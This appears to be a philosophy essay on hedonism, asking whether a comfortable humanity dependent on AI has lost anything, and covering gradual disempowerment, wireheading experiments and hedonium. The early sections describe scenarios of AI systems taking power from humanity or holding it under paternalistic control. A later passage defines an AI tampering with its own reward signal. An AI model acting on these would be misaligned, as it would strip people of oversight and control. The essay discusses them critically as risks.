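# Wireheading, Hedonium and the Claim That a Contented Humanity Dependent on AI Has Lost Nothing

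## Hedonism and the claim that a contented, dependent humanity has lost nothing

Contented dependence is a lasting condition in which people are comfortable and satisfied while artificial intelligence (AI) runs what they can no longer run themselves. Suppose that a few generations from now AI systems grow the food, run the power stations, diagnose and treat disease, and draft the laws and budgets. People are healthy, live long and rarely worry about money, and they fill their days with friends, games and music. Parliaments still meet, but the members approve whatever the systems recommend because nobody can check it. No one could run a hospital or an electricity grid without AI, and people have no realistic way of learning how, or of taking back control if they wanted to.

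Hedonism, one of the oldest theories in moral philosophy, holds that a life goes well only to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. A hedonist can argue that a contented humanity dependent on AI has lost nothing, because its people enjoy their lives. But hedonism also seems to favour futures that many people find repellent. One is wireheading, which means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward systems. Another is a universe full of hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from the resources it uses.

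Some writers on AI regard a comfortable loss of power as a likely future. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes an outcome in which humanity survives without power but enjoys any quality of life that fairly modest resources can buy. AIs with even a slight regard for human welfare might bring this about. In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected that "disempowerment" is too vague, since it can cover a world in which humans receive less than 1% of all income and have a high standard of living. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost effective influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. More automation is not enough to meet this definition, and formal authority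 can outlast real influence, as in the parliaments above.

### The no-loss claim as an argument

Someone who sees nothing to regret in this future can argue as follows.

1. How good an outcome is depends only on how well the beings in it fare.
2. How well a being fares depends only on its pleasure and pain (or, in another version, on its contentment).
3. People in contented dependence have at least as much pleasure (or contentment) as people had before.
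4. So a humanity in contented dependence has lost nothing that matters.

The conclusion is the no-loss claim. Both philosophical premises have some appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* observes that it is tempting to think that well-being is ultimately all that can matter morally. It is also hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. The premise about how much pleasure people have is part of the description of the case. A sceptic may well doubt that AI would keep people happy for long, but that doubt is about whether contented dependence will ever exist, and it leaves open what to think of it if it does.

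Hedonists who value contentment may judge the claim differently from those who value pleasure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, Epicurus took happiness to be the complete absence of bodily and mental pain, and he advised his followers to want only the bare necessities. An Epicurean might find little missing from a life of well-managed dependence on AI. Jeremy Bentham, the English reformer who founded modern utilitarianism, valued pleasures by their intensity and duration, so that a longer or stronger pleasure is always better than a shorter or weaker one. A follower of Bentham might therefore object that people who have as much pleasure as before may still have far less than they could.

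The step from premise 3 to the conclusion also assumes that loss is measured against the past, so that having "as much as before" means having lost nothing. A child who inherits a fortune and never learns of it is no poorer than the day before, but most people would still say the child had missed out on something.

### Hedonism, welfarism and total hedonic utilitarianism

Hedonism, as defined above, is a view about what is good *for* the one who lives a life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a separate name, Value Hedonism, for the broader view that pleasure is the only thing of value in itself anywhere. Welfarism is the view that how good an outcome is depends only on how well the beings in it fare, whatever faring well consists in. Total hedonic utilitarianism is the view that we ought to bring about the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain, counting every being that does or could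 exist. If p is the pleasure in a life and n the pain, a total hedonic utilitarian ranks outcomes by the sum

(p₁ − n₁) + (p₂ − n₂) + (p₃ − n₃) + …

with one term for each being that ever lives.

People often hold both hedonism and welfarism, but someone can accept the first and reject the second. A judge might believe that pain is the only thing that makes a prisoner's life go worse, and also that the world is better when murderers suffer as they deserve. This judge is a hedonist but rejects welfarism, because the judge thinks the suffering makes the outcome better without benefiting anyone.

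A welfarist can likewise reject total hedonic utilitarianism. Suppose we could measure pleasure in units, which no one can yet do, and had to choose between giving 12 units to someone who has 90 and giving 10 units to someone who has 5. A total hedonic utilitarian would give the 12 units, while a welfarist who puts the worse off first would give the 10 and still consider only how people fare.

A person can accept both hedonism and welfarism but refuse to add up pleasure across everyone who might exist. Suppose ten people have 80 units of pleasure each, and ninety more people could be created with 10 units each. A total hedonic utilitarian favours creating them because the total would rise from 800 to 1,700. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, and creating new happy beings does not by itself make it better. Creating the ninety would not benefit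 the original ten, and if the ninety were never created, they would not exist to be deprived of anything.

The no-loss argument relies only on hedonism and welfarism, so its defender does not have to think that anyone ought to maximize total pleasure.

### Rival theories of welfare and the experience machine

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy.

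Objective list theories and desire theories can both challenge the premise that welfare is only pleasure or contentment. An objective list may include autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "the informed and reflective living of one's own life for oneself". People under the permanent care of AI could lack much of this without noticing. Desire theories give a less settled answer. People who remember running their own affairs may want to do so again, and that desire would go unfulfilled. Their great-grandchildren may have no such desire. They would resemble the orphan monk, a standard example in this literature. Raised in a monastery from a very early age, he is free to leave and become a cook or a gardener, but he has no conception of either life and chooses to stay. He gets what he wants, yet he might have been better off outside. Such cases have led some desire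 theorists to ask what a person would want if fully informed. Nobody can say with confidence what people born into contented dependence would want if they were well informed.

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give people whatever experiences they thought most valuable or enjoyable, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of their lives. While on the machine, they would not know they were on it. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do certain things and to be a certain way, not only to have the experience of it.

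If Nozick is right, two lives can feel the same from the inside but differ in how good they are, so a survey showing that dependent people feel as happy as their ancestors did would not settle whether they had lost anything. Hedonists can reply that pleasure comes most reliably to people who pursue other things for their own sake. They can therefore explain why we value real achievement, and even approve of our doing so, without granting that achievement is good in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rates this as the hedonist's strongest defence and warns against dismissing hedonism on a quick reading of Nozick's thought experiment.

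### Loss of influence as an existential catastrophe

Many researchers who study the long-term future would call contented dependence a disaster on the scale of human extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the usual definition of an existential risk as a danger that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or will suffer the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe happens when such a risk comes true, and people can live through it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of an AI that takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as humans have conserved giant pandas. Bostrom's list of failures includes a future that has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial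 ingredient.

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and five co-authors applied the idea to a slow loss of human influence, for which they introduced the term "gradual disempowerment". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) explains, in a critique of such scenarios, that they contrast this process, in which no AI has to seize power, with the sudden loss of control in older accounts of AI takeover. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they needed people to function. Once AI does nearly every job better or more cheaply, organisations that keep humans in those jobs lose out to those that do not. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits then has little reason to represent its citizens. Companies that gain from replacing people can use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement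 easier. The paper argues that humans could permanently lose their influence over all of these systems, and it counts that loss as an existential catastrophe.

They also forecast that a civilisation that no longer needs people may stop providing the large amount of resources that human flourishing takes, which could end in extinction or something like it. A defender of the no-loss claim can accept this as a warning, since hungry or dead people have obviously lost something. The dispute is about the case in which the forecast proves wrong, and people lose their influence for good but stay comfortable. Anyone who thinks permanent disempowerment is a catastrophe in itself will still call this a catastrophe. The defender replies that influence was only ever a means of keeping people well, and that people who are well without it do not need it. Aristocrats lost much of their relative power during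 the Industrial Revolution, and they did not necessarily live worse for it.

Krook (2025) considers this case in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagining an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. People let it make their decisions because it makes better ones, and they gradually lose the skill of deciding for themselves. Eventually the AI holds the whole species under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian takes charge of a person who cannot manage alone. Krook counts this as an existential risk, arguing that the loss of autonomy is a harm "for which no reward can adequately ...".

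The main support for that claim is a comparison with slave owners in the American South, who defended slavery by saying that slaves were happy. Krook answers them by citing Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. This refutes the slave owners by showing that their premise was false, but the no-loss claim concerns people who really are happy. Krook also maintains that nobody deprived of freedom can be truly happy. If that were true of people under a kindly AI, contented dependence would be impossible, but this would not show that it is bad. To defeat the no-loss claim, Krook would have to show that autonomy matters even to someone who is truly happy, which the paper lists as an assumption.

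A critic can also question the comparison with the past without disputing the premises about welfare. Bostrom measures a catastrophe against what humanity could have achieved. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, roughly 10¹⁸ years of human life are still to come. Bostrom's lower bound for biological humans spread across the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years of life, about 10¹⁶ times as many. Suppose that a contented humanity stays on Earth while AIs use everything else for purposes that involve no pleasure. Nobody's welfare has fallen, but nearly all the pleasure that could have existed never will. A hedonist who counts possible people has reason to call that a catastrophe, but one with a person-affecting view may see no loss.

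In this argument, "potential" could mean the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects that reading with the case of a world dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible under the dictatorship, so potential in this sense has hardly dropped, although something terrible has plainly happened. Greaves prefers expected value, which weights each possible future by its probability. Suppose humanity's future is worth 1,000 units of pleasure if people keep control and 100 if they live in contented dependence, and that dependence, once it begins, has a 1% chance of ending. The expected value then falls from 1,000 to 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 109, a loss of about 89%. So the situation can be catastrophic even if people could regain control, as long as they very probably never will. Greaves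 treats such cases as generally involving a great loss of total welfare, but allows that a large enough loss of some other kind of value could also qualify.

Welfarists deny that this other kind of value exists. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, regards the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the arts and the hope of a more just society. Adams thinks the shape of human history matters as well as the quality of life at any one time. On this view, a humanity that stopped pursuing the project would have lost something, however pleasant its life. Bostrom also makes a more cautious argument that doesn't rely on Adams's view. Our understanding of value may well be confused, so it is very valuable to keep the ability to recognise mistakes and change course. People who accept contented dependence because they are sure of hedonism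 give up that ability, and if hedonism is false, they may never be able to correct their mistake.

The debate about the no-loss claim therefore depends largely on hedonism, which raises two questions. Is a happy, permanent life under the care of AI a milder version of wireheading? And if hedonism leads to a universe of hedonium, does that discredit the claim that a humanity living this way has lost nothing?

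## Wireheading and whether it produces pleasure

People usually picture wireheading as a surgically implanted electrode deep in the brain that, when the current is switched on, gives the kind of pleasure they would otherwise get from a good meal or an evening with friends. The American science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word. In his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* and later stories, wireheads have an implant that stimulates the brain's pleasure centre, and they usually die because they stop looking after themselves. In the stories, the idea comes from real experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

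Wireheading differs from Nozick's experience machine, whose users mistake a simulated life for a real one. A wirehead can know that they have a wire in their head, so objections to the machine based on deception don't apply to wireheading. Ordinary drug use is more similar, since drugs also act on the reward systems. But a swallowed or smoked drug travels through the whole body, and repeated doses tend to lose their effect and lead to withdrawal. A wirehead's device acts at a chosen place in the brain, where it could deliver a chemical instead of a current, as neuroscientists have done with rats.

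AI researchers also use "wireheading" to describe a system tampering with its own reward signal. A game-playing program that learns from its score would be wireheading if it rewrote the score in the computer's memory and stopped trying to win. The program need not feel anything to do this, so this kind of wireheading has little bearing on whether pleasure is the only good.

People who worry that hedonism favours wireheading assume that wireheading would feel very good. The experiments that inspired the idea of wireheading are weaker evidence for this than they first appear.

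### The rats that pressed for current

The psychologist James Olds later described the discovery in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*. In the early 1950s he put a rat with an electrode in or near its hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, into an enclosure about three feet square. Each time the rat entered one corner, he switched on the current for about half a second. The rat returned after the first pulse, returned sooner after the second, and stayed after the third. Olds could then steer it to any corner an observer chose by stimulating it after each step in the right direction.

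Olds and Peter Milner tested which parts of the brain had this effect by putting rats in a small box with a large lever that switched on the current. Rats pressed the lever about once every ten seconds at mildly rewarding sites and more than twice a second at the strongest ones. Between a quarter and a third of the sites tested were rewarding, and the current clearly deterred the rats at only about one site in twelve.

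Some colleagues suspected that the current merely excited the rats, making them hit the large lever in their small box by accident. Others suggested that each pulse left something like an itch, which the next pulse relieved. Olds tested both ideas in a maze where the only reward was brain stimulation. Hungry rats ran to the goal faster for the current than for food, and they made fewer wrong turns with successive trials, which mere agitation would not explain. They also ran without errors 24 hours after the last pulse, when any itch should have gone.

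To reach the lever that delivered the stimulation, the rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and they tolerated four times as much shock as a hungry rat will accept to reach food. In another experiment, rats could eat for only 45 minutes a day, which was enough to keep them healthy. When Olds offered them brain stimulation during the same 45 minutes, they stopped eating almost completely and would have starved if he had not stepped in.

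These tests all measure how hard a rat will work for the current, not how the current feels. Olds wrote that his first rat had an "excited and happy look", and joked that he could tell because he had gone among the rats and learned their language.

### Patient B-19

Human patients can describe what brain stimulation feels like, so their reports should show whether it produces pleasure. Olds thought the reports were often confused but "repeatedly positive". The most famous patient, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old man with a history of epilepsy, depression and drug abuse. He was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to become a subject of the psychiatrist Robert Heath. Heath put electrodes into his septal region, which is deep in the front of the brain, close to the nucleus accumbens, a centre of the reward system. One purpose was to change the patient's sexual orientation,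 which doctors would now regard as unethical.

Heath gave B-19 a button to stimulate his own brain. By Heath's account, quoted in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, B-19 pressed it 1,200, 1,500 and 900 times in three separate three-hour periods. The highest count averages one press about every seven seconds. B-19 protested when the researchers took the button away. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, wrote that B-19 reported, and they observed, pleasure and euphoria from the stimulation.

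### "Wanting" and "liking"

Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, doubt that the current gave either Olds's rats or B-19 much pleasure. They base this doubt on a distinction between two parts of reward that usually occur together. "Wanting" makes a reward, or anything that signals it, attractive and hard to ignore. "Liking" is the reaction to the reward once it arrives. Both occur when someone smells fresh bread, walks into the bakery and enjoys the first bite. They also learn where to find good bread, and learning is the third part of reward. In quotation marks, the words refer to reactions that researchers can detect in behaviour or in the brain. Without quotation marks, liking means a conscious feeling of pleasure and wanting means a conscious desire.

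To separate the two, researchers measure "liking" by an animal's facial reactions to taste, which don't depend on how hard it works. Newborn babies, apes and rats all lick their lips or stick out their tongues when they taste something sweet, and gape when they taste something bitter. In the rat version of the test, which Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015) describe in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, the experimenter runs liquid into the rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat doesn't have to seek it out or choose to drink it. Its reactions depend on more than the taste. Very salty water normally disgusts rats, but rats that are short of salt show "liking" for it, and rats that have felt sick after a sweet drink later gape at the same sweetness.

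Researchers then changed one part of reward to see whether the other changed too. The results suggest that pleasure doesn't depend on dopamine, the chemical messenger scientists once regarded as its source in the brain. Rats that have lost about 99% of the dopamine in the relevant circuits may stop eating altogether, but they still show normal "liking" when sugar reaches their tongues. People with Parkinson's disease, who have also lost much of their dopamine, still give sweet tastes normal ratings. Extra dopamine makes mice run harder for a sweet reward without making them "like" it more. Some Parkinson's patients on high doses of drugs that mimic dopamine start to gamble or shop compulsively, but they typically don't report intense pleasure.

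In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein ran the face test with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, one of the places where rats stimulate themselves most eagerly. With the current on, rats ate at least four times as much as usual. If the current had made food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more when they tasted sugar. They did not, and if anything they gaped more, as rats do at bitter tastes.

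The current might still have been pleasant in itself without improving the taste of food, so Berridge and Kringelbach went back to the human cases. They point out that Heath never quoted B-19 saying the stimulation felt good, or described him exclaiming with pleasure. The current increased B-19's desire for sex without satisfying it, and made him want to press the button again. Berridge and Kringelbach may be too sceptical, since Moan and Heath say they saw signs of pleasure as well as hearing about it. But Moan and Heath were summarising the success of their own treatment, and without B-19's own words a reader can't easily tell great pleasure from a powerful urge to continue.

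In an earlier paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath reported on two patients and concluded that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. A case in José Delgado's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* suggests how this might feel. For seventeen weeks, a counter recorded how often a man with narcolepsy stimulated each of several points in his brain, and he chose the septal region most often. Stimulating it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and was often impatient and anxious.

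Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a more extreme case from 1986. A woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her thalamus and could adjust the current herself. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button, neglecting her family and hygiene, until she had an open sore on the finger she used. But her doctors also recorded anxiety and extreme thirst.

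Later patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens fit the theory better than B-19 does. In a 2008 study by Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues, which Berridge and Kringelbach cite, patients usually could not tell whether the current was on, and the researchers saw no "liking" effects. One man noticed no change in himself, but remarked that he was in Cologne and had never visited its cathedral, and he went the day after the operation. A woman said she wished to take up bowling again, which she had last enjoyed 12 years earlier.

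"Wanting" without "liking" may even be miserable. Berridge and Kringelbach compare it to the punishment of Tantalus, whom the gods left hungry and thirsty with food and drink just out of reach. They do not rule out that some electrodes have caused pleasure, and they note that Olds left the question open in his last publication.

### A patient who asked to be happier

One patient's case is harder to explain by "wanting" alone. He was a 33-year-old German who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried the stimulator at settings from 1 to 5 volts. At each setting, the patient rated his well-being and his anxiety from 1 to 10. Nautilus reports the following ratings.

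| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the patient broke into a huge smile and said that it was like being high on drugs. This is the kind of evidence that Berridge and Kringelbach found missing in B-19. They could reply that part of his happiness was relief, because his anxiety vanished at the same setting, and they accept that electrodes can relieve distress. They also think that people sometimes mistake strong "wanting" for pleasure. A hedonist would welcome relief anyway, since less pain makes a life better. But this was one man trying a range of settings, and his ratings don't show whether he would still have felt that way after months at 4 volts. More current did not always help, because at 5 volts he felt an ecstasy that was almost out of control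 and his anxiety returned.

He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which left his mood and anxiety at roughly normal levels and saved the battery. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for their moods to rise and fall. The patient gave in, but he later stopped coming to his check-ups and the doctors lost track of him.

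The doctor made the decision, and Synofzik and two colleagues defended it in a 2012 article, "How Happy Is Too Happy?". They argued that doctors are not obliged to go beyond the level a treatment requires just because a patient asks, and pointed out that patients don't choose their pacemaker settings. The comparison is weak, as Nautilus observes, because few people know how to regulate a heartbeat but everyone is an expert on their own mood. Synofzik and his colleagues were mainly concerned that nobody had shown that a higher setting would do the patient any good. They did not think it wrong in itself to make someone happier in this way. If hedonism is true, whether the higher setting would have been good for him depends on how much pleasure and pain it would have brought him over the rest of his life, which nobody knew.

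### Hedonic hotspots

A better way to look for pleasure in the brain is to find places where stimulation increases "liking" itself. In the studies that Castro and colleagues review, researchers injected tiny amounts of an opioid drug at many points in the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens in rats, then ran sugar water into the rats' mouths. At one site of about a cubic millimetre, the drug tripled the number of "liking" reactions. At a similar-sized site further back it reduced them, and elsewhere in the shell it made no difference. Yet the rats ate two to eight times as much as usual wherever in the shell the drug was injected, so measuring only eating would have made the whole shell look like a pleasure centre.

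Neuroscientists call such sites hedonic hotspots. Another lies in the ventral pallidum, a nearby structure. Damage there makes rats react to sugar with disgust, so this hotspot seems necessary for normal enjoyment as well as able to increase it. The two hotspots depend on each other. If researchers block opioid signals in one, stimulating the other no longer raises "liking". Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that a human hotspot might measure about a cubic centimetre, if hotspots grow in proportion to the brain.

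"Liking" can increase without "wanting" increasing too. A drug that acts on a different type of opioid receptor, the kappa receptor, raised "liking" in the accumbens hotspot, but the rats did not consistently eat more. This suggests that wireheading could increase pleasure without making its users press the button compulsively.

Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, found a further hotspot in the olfactory tubercle, a structure next to the accumbens that receives signals about smell. On different days, they injected rats with an opioid, orexin (a natural brain chemical involved in hunger and arousal) or muscimol (which quietens neurons), and 25 minutes later gave them a weak sugar solution for one minute. In 13 rats injected in the part of the tubercle nearest the midline, "liking" reactions rose to 173% of the control level with the opioid, 183% with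 orexin and 198% with muscimol. In 12 rats injected further from the midline, no drug raised "liking", and the opioid reduced it to 61%.

The rats made none of these faces before the sugar arrived. The drugs seem to have amplified the pleasure of a sweet taste without causing any reaction by themselves. A wirehead whose device worked this way would enjoy dinner more, but would still need the food to feel that pleasure. Murata and Berridge used only one dose of each drug, though, and a taste test could miss pleasure unrelated to taste. In earlier work on the accumbens, rats came to prefer a place where they had received opioid injections in the hotspot, but not one where they had received injections elsewhere in the shell. The hotspot injections may have felt good on their own, although the rats' preference is again evidence about what they seek.

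Even a large rise in "liking" would not prove a rise in felt pleasure. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, argues that "liking" reactions can happen without conscious feeling. In one experiment he describes, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and were willing to pay more for it, but their reported mood had not changed. "Liking" and felt pleasure usually occur together, but a hedonist who values pleasure because of how it feels needs evidence about the feeling too.

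### What hedonists should say about electrodes

A rat or a person who presses a button thousands of times "wants" the current, but hedonists put no value on "wanting" itself. Suppose a woman gets 50 units of pleasure a day from her work, her friends and her meals, and then an electrode makes her press a button all day for 5 units. A hedonist can say that the electrode has made her life much worse, however eagerly she presses. So hedonists need not endorse the electrodes of the 1950s and 1960s. Philosophers who imagine a blissful button-presser, as J. J. C. Smart did with his electrode operator, have to stipulate the pleasure, because those experiments did not establish it.

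This reply works only while the technology is poor. If a better device gave the same woman 500 units a day, and nobody else suffered for it, a hedonist would have to say that each day on the device was ten times as good for her as a day of her old life. The hedonist could still object if she neglected herself and died early. But if she would otherwise have had 40 more years at 50 units a day, she would match that total after four years on the device, and every further day would be a gain. A device that raised "liking" and left her able to look after herself would remove even this objection.

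### Gómez Emilsson's design for lasting pleasure

In *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), Andrés Gómez Emilsson tries to work out what such a method would look like. He uses "wirehead" broadly, for anyone who has changed their reward system in order to be happy all the time. He distinguishes three kinds of pleasure. Fast euphoria is the energetic kind that people get from stimulants, exercise or looking forward to something. Slow euphoria is the relaxed kind that comes from opioids, a massage or a hug. Spiritual euphoria comes from a changed view of life as a whole, which people seek through philosophy, meditation or psychedelic drugs.

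Gómez Emilsson thinks that careless attempts at wireheading fail in three ways. One is that the brain may adapt, so that each dose of a drug does less than the last and stopping brings on the opposite feeling. Someone who uses stimulants to feel elated, for example, ends up with a long, low-level depression. According to the essay, electrodes in the nucleus accumbens avoid this problem, because the bliss they produce does not seem to fade. But much of the evidence for this is that animals and people keep pressing the button, and if Berridge and Kringelbach are right, that shows only that the "wanting" persists.

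The second danger is that one pleasure takes over a person's life. Fast euphoria reinforces whatever the person is doing at the time, which is why people on methamphetamine can repeat a single pleasant task for tens of hours. It also makes them think less far ahead. Someone who would normally save for retirement in 2059 may care only about the next few hours while on the drug.

The third danger comes from competition. Gómez Emilsson imagines "pure replicators", minds that put everything into surviving and multiplying and do not care how they or anyone else feels. They spend no resources on enjoyment, so they could outcompete happy people who have stopped being useful. He concludes that wireheads need to stay useful. They should always feel good, but also understand their surroundings accurately, produce information that others value, and be able to break out of repetitive thoughts and moods.

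His solution is to rotate the three pleasures. Each would temporarily dull the brain's response to itself and make the next one easier to feel, so that nobody would want to stay in the same state for long. Fast euphoria would lead to spiritual euphoria, spiritual to slow, and slow back to fast. The essay imagines two people, Link and Leona, whose cycle takes 24 hours. They work energetically in the morning, explore strange and creative states of mind in the afternoon, and relax deeply at night. Unlike Niven's wireheads, they have jobs and friends and look after themselves. They also still enjoy ordinary activities, although the changes to their brains guarantee that enjoyment.

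Nobody has built or tested anything like this. Gómez Emilsson expects it to take billions of dollars and extensive experimentation with drugs, implants and genetic changes over the coming centuries. The essay's closest thing to supporting data is his analysis of a social network where hundreds of thousands of users recorded their moods, choosing from 176 words. People who felt "blessed", "blissful" or "loved" tended to stay in positive moods for unusually long. This is evidence about how moods follow one another in ordinary brains, but it does not show that anyone could rearrange the sequence or remove the bad moods without doing harm.

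The distinction between "wanting" and "liking" also raises doubt about how much Link and Leona enjoy the morning phase of the cycle. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that some of the euphoria of cocaine and amphetamine is intense "wanting", which makes everything seem attractive and which the user mistakes for pleasure. If fast euphoria in general is like that, Link and Leona may be highly motivated in the mornings but enjoy them less than they think.

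The economics are just as speculative. Gómez Emilsson hopes that wireheads could support themselves by discovering new and better states of mind and selling the knowledge of how to reach them. He admits that a society of pure replicators would have no use for that knowledge. Much of his design is meant to keep happy people alert, sociable and employable. Someone who cared only about the total amount of pleasure would keep those features only if they increased that total.

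## Hedonium and how much pleasure it could produce

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure possible from the resources it uses. It might be a computer running very simple happy minds, or a kind of living tissue, but nobody has made any or even drawn up a design. Someone who cares only about the total amount of pleasure has no special reason to keep it in human brains, which also use energy to control breathing and balance, recognise faces and remember things. That energy might produce more pleasure in something built for pleasure alone.

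The word "hedonium" comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Shulman considered computers that could emulate animal nervous systems using much less energy than the animals do. He called such hardware hedonium if it were designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and dolorium if it were designed to produce as much pain as possible.

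### How hedonium differs from related ideas

Wireheading changes a being that already exists. Link and Leona, the imaginary wireheads in Gómez Emilsson's essay, would still be themselves after the changes to their brains, and they would enjoy the results. Making hedonium means replacing existing beings or starting from scratch. If someone took Link apart and made hedonium from his atoms, there might be far more pleasure in the world, but Link wouldn't be there to feel it.

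Some writers use "utilitronium" as another word for hedonium. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Hedonium*, it can also refer more broadly to whatever a utilitarian thinks is ultimately valuable. For utilitarians who value satisfied preferences instead of pleasure, utilitronium could be very dull. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a digital mind could be designed to want only that there be at least fourteen stars. A billion copies of that mind would all get what they want, even if none of them felt anything. A "utilitronium shockwave" would spread in every direction, converting matter into utilitronium, though Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) notes that the accelerating expansion of the universe seems to limit how far it could go.

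Computronium is matter organised to compute as efficiently as possible. It could forecast the weather or play chess, but it would produce pleasure only if it ran a mind that felt pleasure. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines an AI that makes computronium and then uses it to run euphoric minds.

Nozick imagined utility monsters, beings that gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. He objected that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to them. Shulman and Bostrom find "monster" a potentially offensive word for beings that might live extraordinarily good lives. They prefer "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They use "super-patient" for a being with superhuman moral status, whose interests would count for more than a human's even if they were no stronger.

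A super-beneficiary could be a digital mind with deep friendships, great knowledge and a memory going back thousands of years. Hedonium would have these things only if they increased its pleasure. It might also consist of minds so small that none matters much individually.

### Pleasure per joule

Stars burn out, and a civilisation can reach only so many of them, so there is a limit to the energy it can ever use. If it spends all of that energy on producing pleasure, then

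total pleasure = energy available × pleasure per joule

and once the energy supply is fixed, only the second number can grow. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, or about 8.6 million joules a day. Someone who gets 50 units of pleasure a day therefore produces about 6 units per million joules. If hedonium could produce 600, it would get a hundred people's worth of pleasure from the energy that keeps one person alive.

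Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons to think that designed minds could produce much more pleasure than humans. Pleasure and pain evolved because they made our ancestors behave in ways that helped them reproduce, and selection did not favor pleasure beyond that. We enjoy food less once we are full, and we get bored. Some pleasures, such as having higher status than other people, are scarce because not everyone can have them at once. A designer could remove these limits. Digital minds might also need fewer resources, since they would not need housing, transport or medicine. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life even if the digital minds are no happier than the human.

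A digital mind could also run thousands of times faster than a brain, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. But Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice as much hardware, so the same hardware could produce about as much experience by running two minds at half the speed. It is also unclear whether the fast mind's year would contain more pleasure. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen describes the intuition that a pleasant experience does more for someone's welfare if it feels longer to them. To apply this to a fast computer, we would need to know what makes an experience feel long, and a higher clock speed may not be enough.

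### Are pleasure and pain equally cheap to produce?

Shulman's essay compares H, the number of hedons (units of pleasure) that the best possible hedonium could produce per joule, with D, the number of dolors (units of pain) that the best possible dolorium could produce per joule. By default, Shulman expects that H = D, "by symmetry".

Ordinary experience seems to count against this. The worst pains feel much stronger than the best pleasures, and few people would accept an hour of being burned in exchange for an hour of any pleasure. Shulman attributes this difference to evolution, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few seconds but can't gain nearly as many in the same time. Shulman and Bostrom later gave the example of a fire. A person who stays in the flames for a few moments may die, whereas starving takes weeks, so no single meal matters as much per second. Animals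 therefore needed pains that would make them act at once, and had less need of equally intense pleasures. An engineer would not have to copy this imbalance, and could design minds whose pleasures were as rewarding as the worst torments are unpleasant.

This explains why human pains might be stronger than human pleasures even if H = D, but it does not show that H = D. If we know nothing about two strangers, we have no reason to pick either as the taller one, but we should not conclude that they are the same height.

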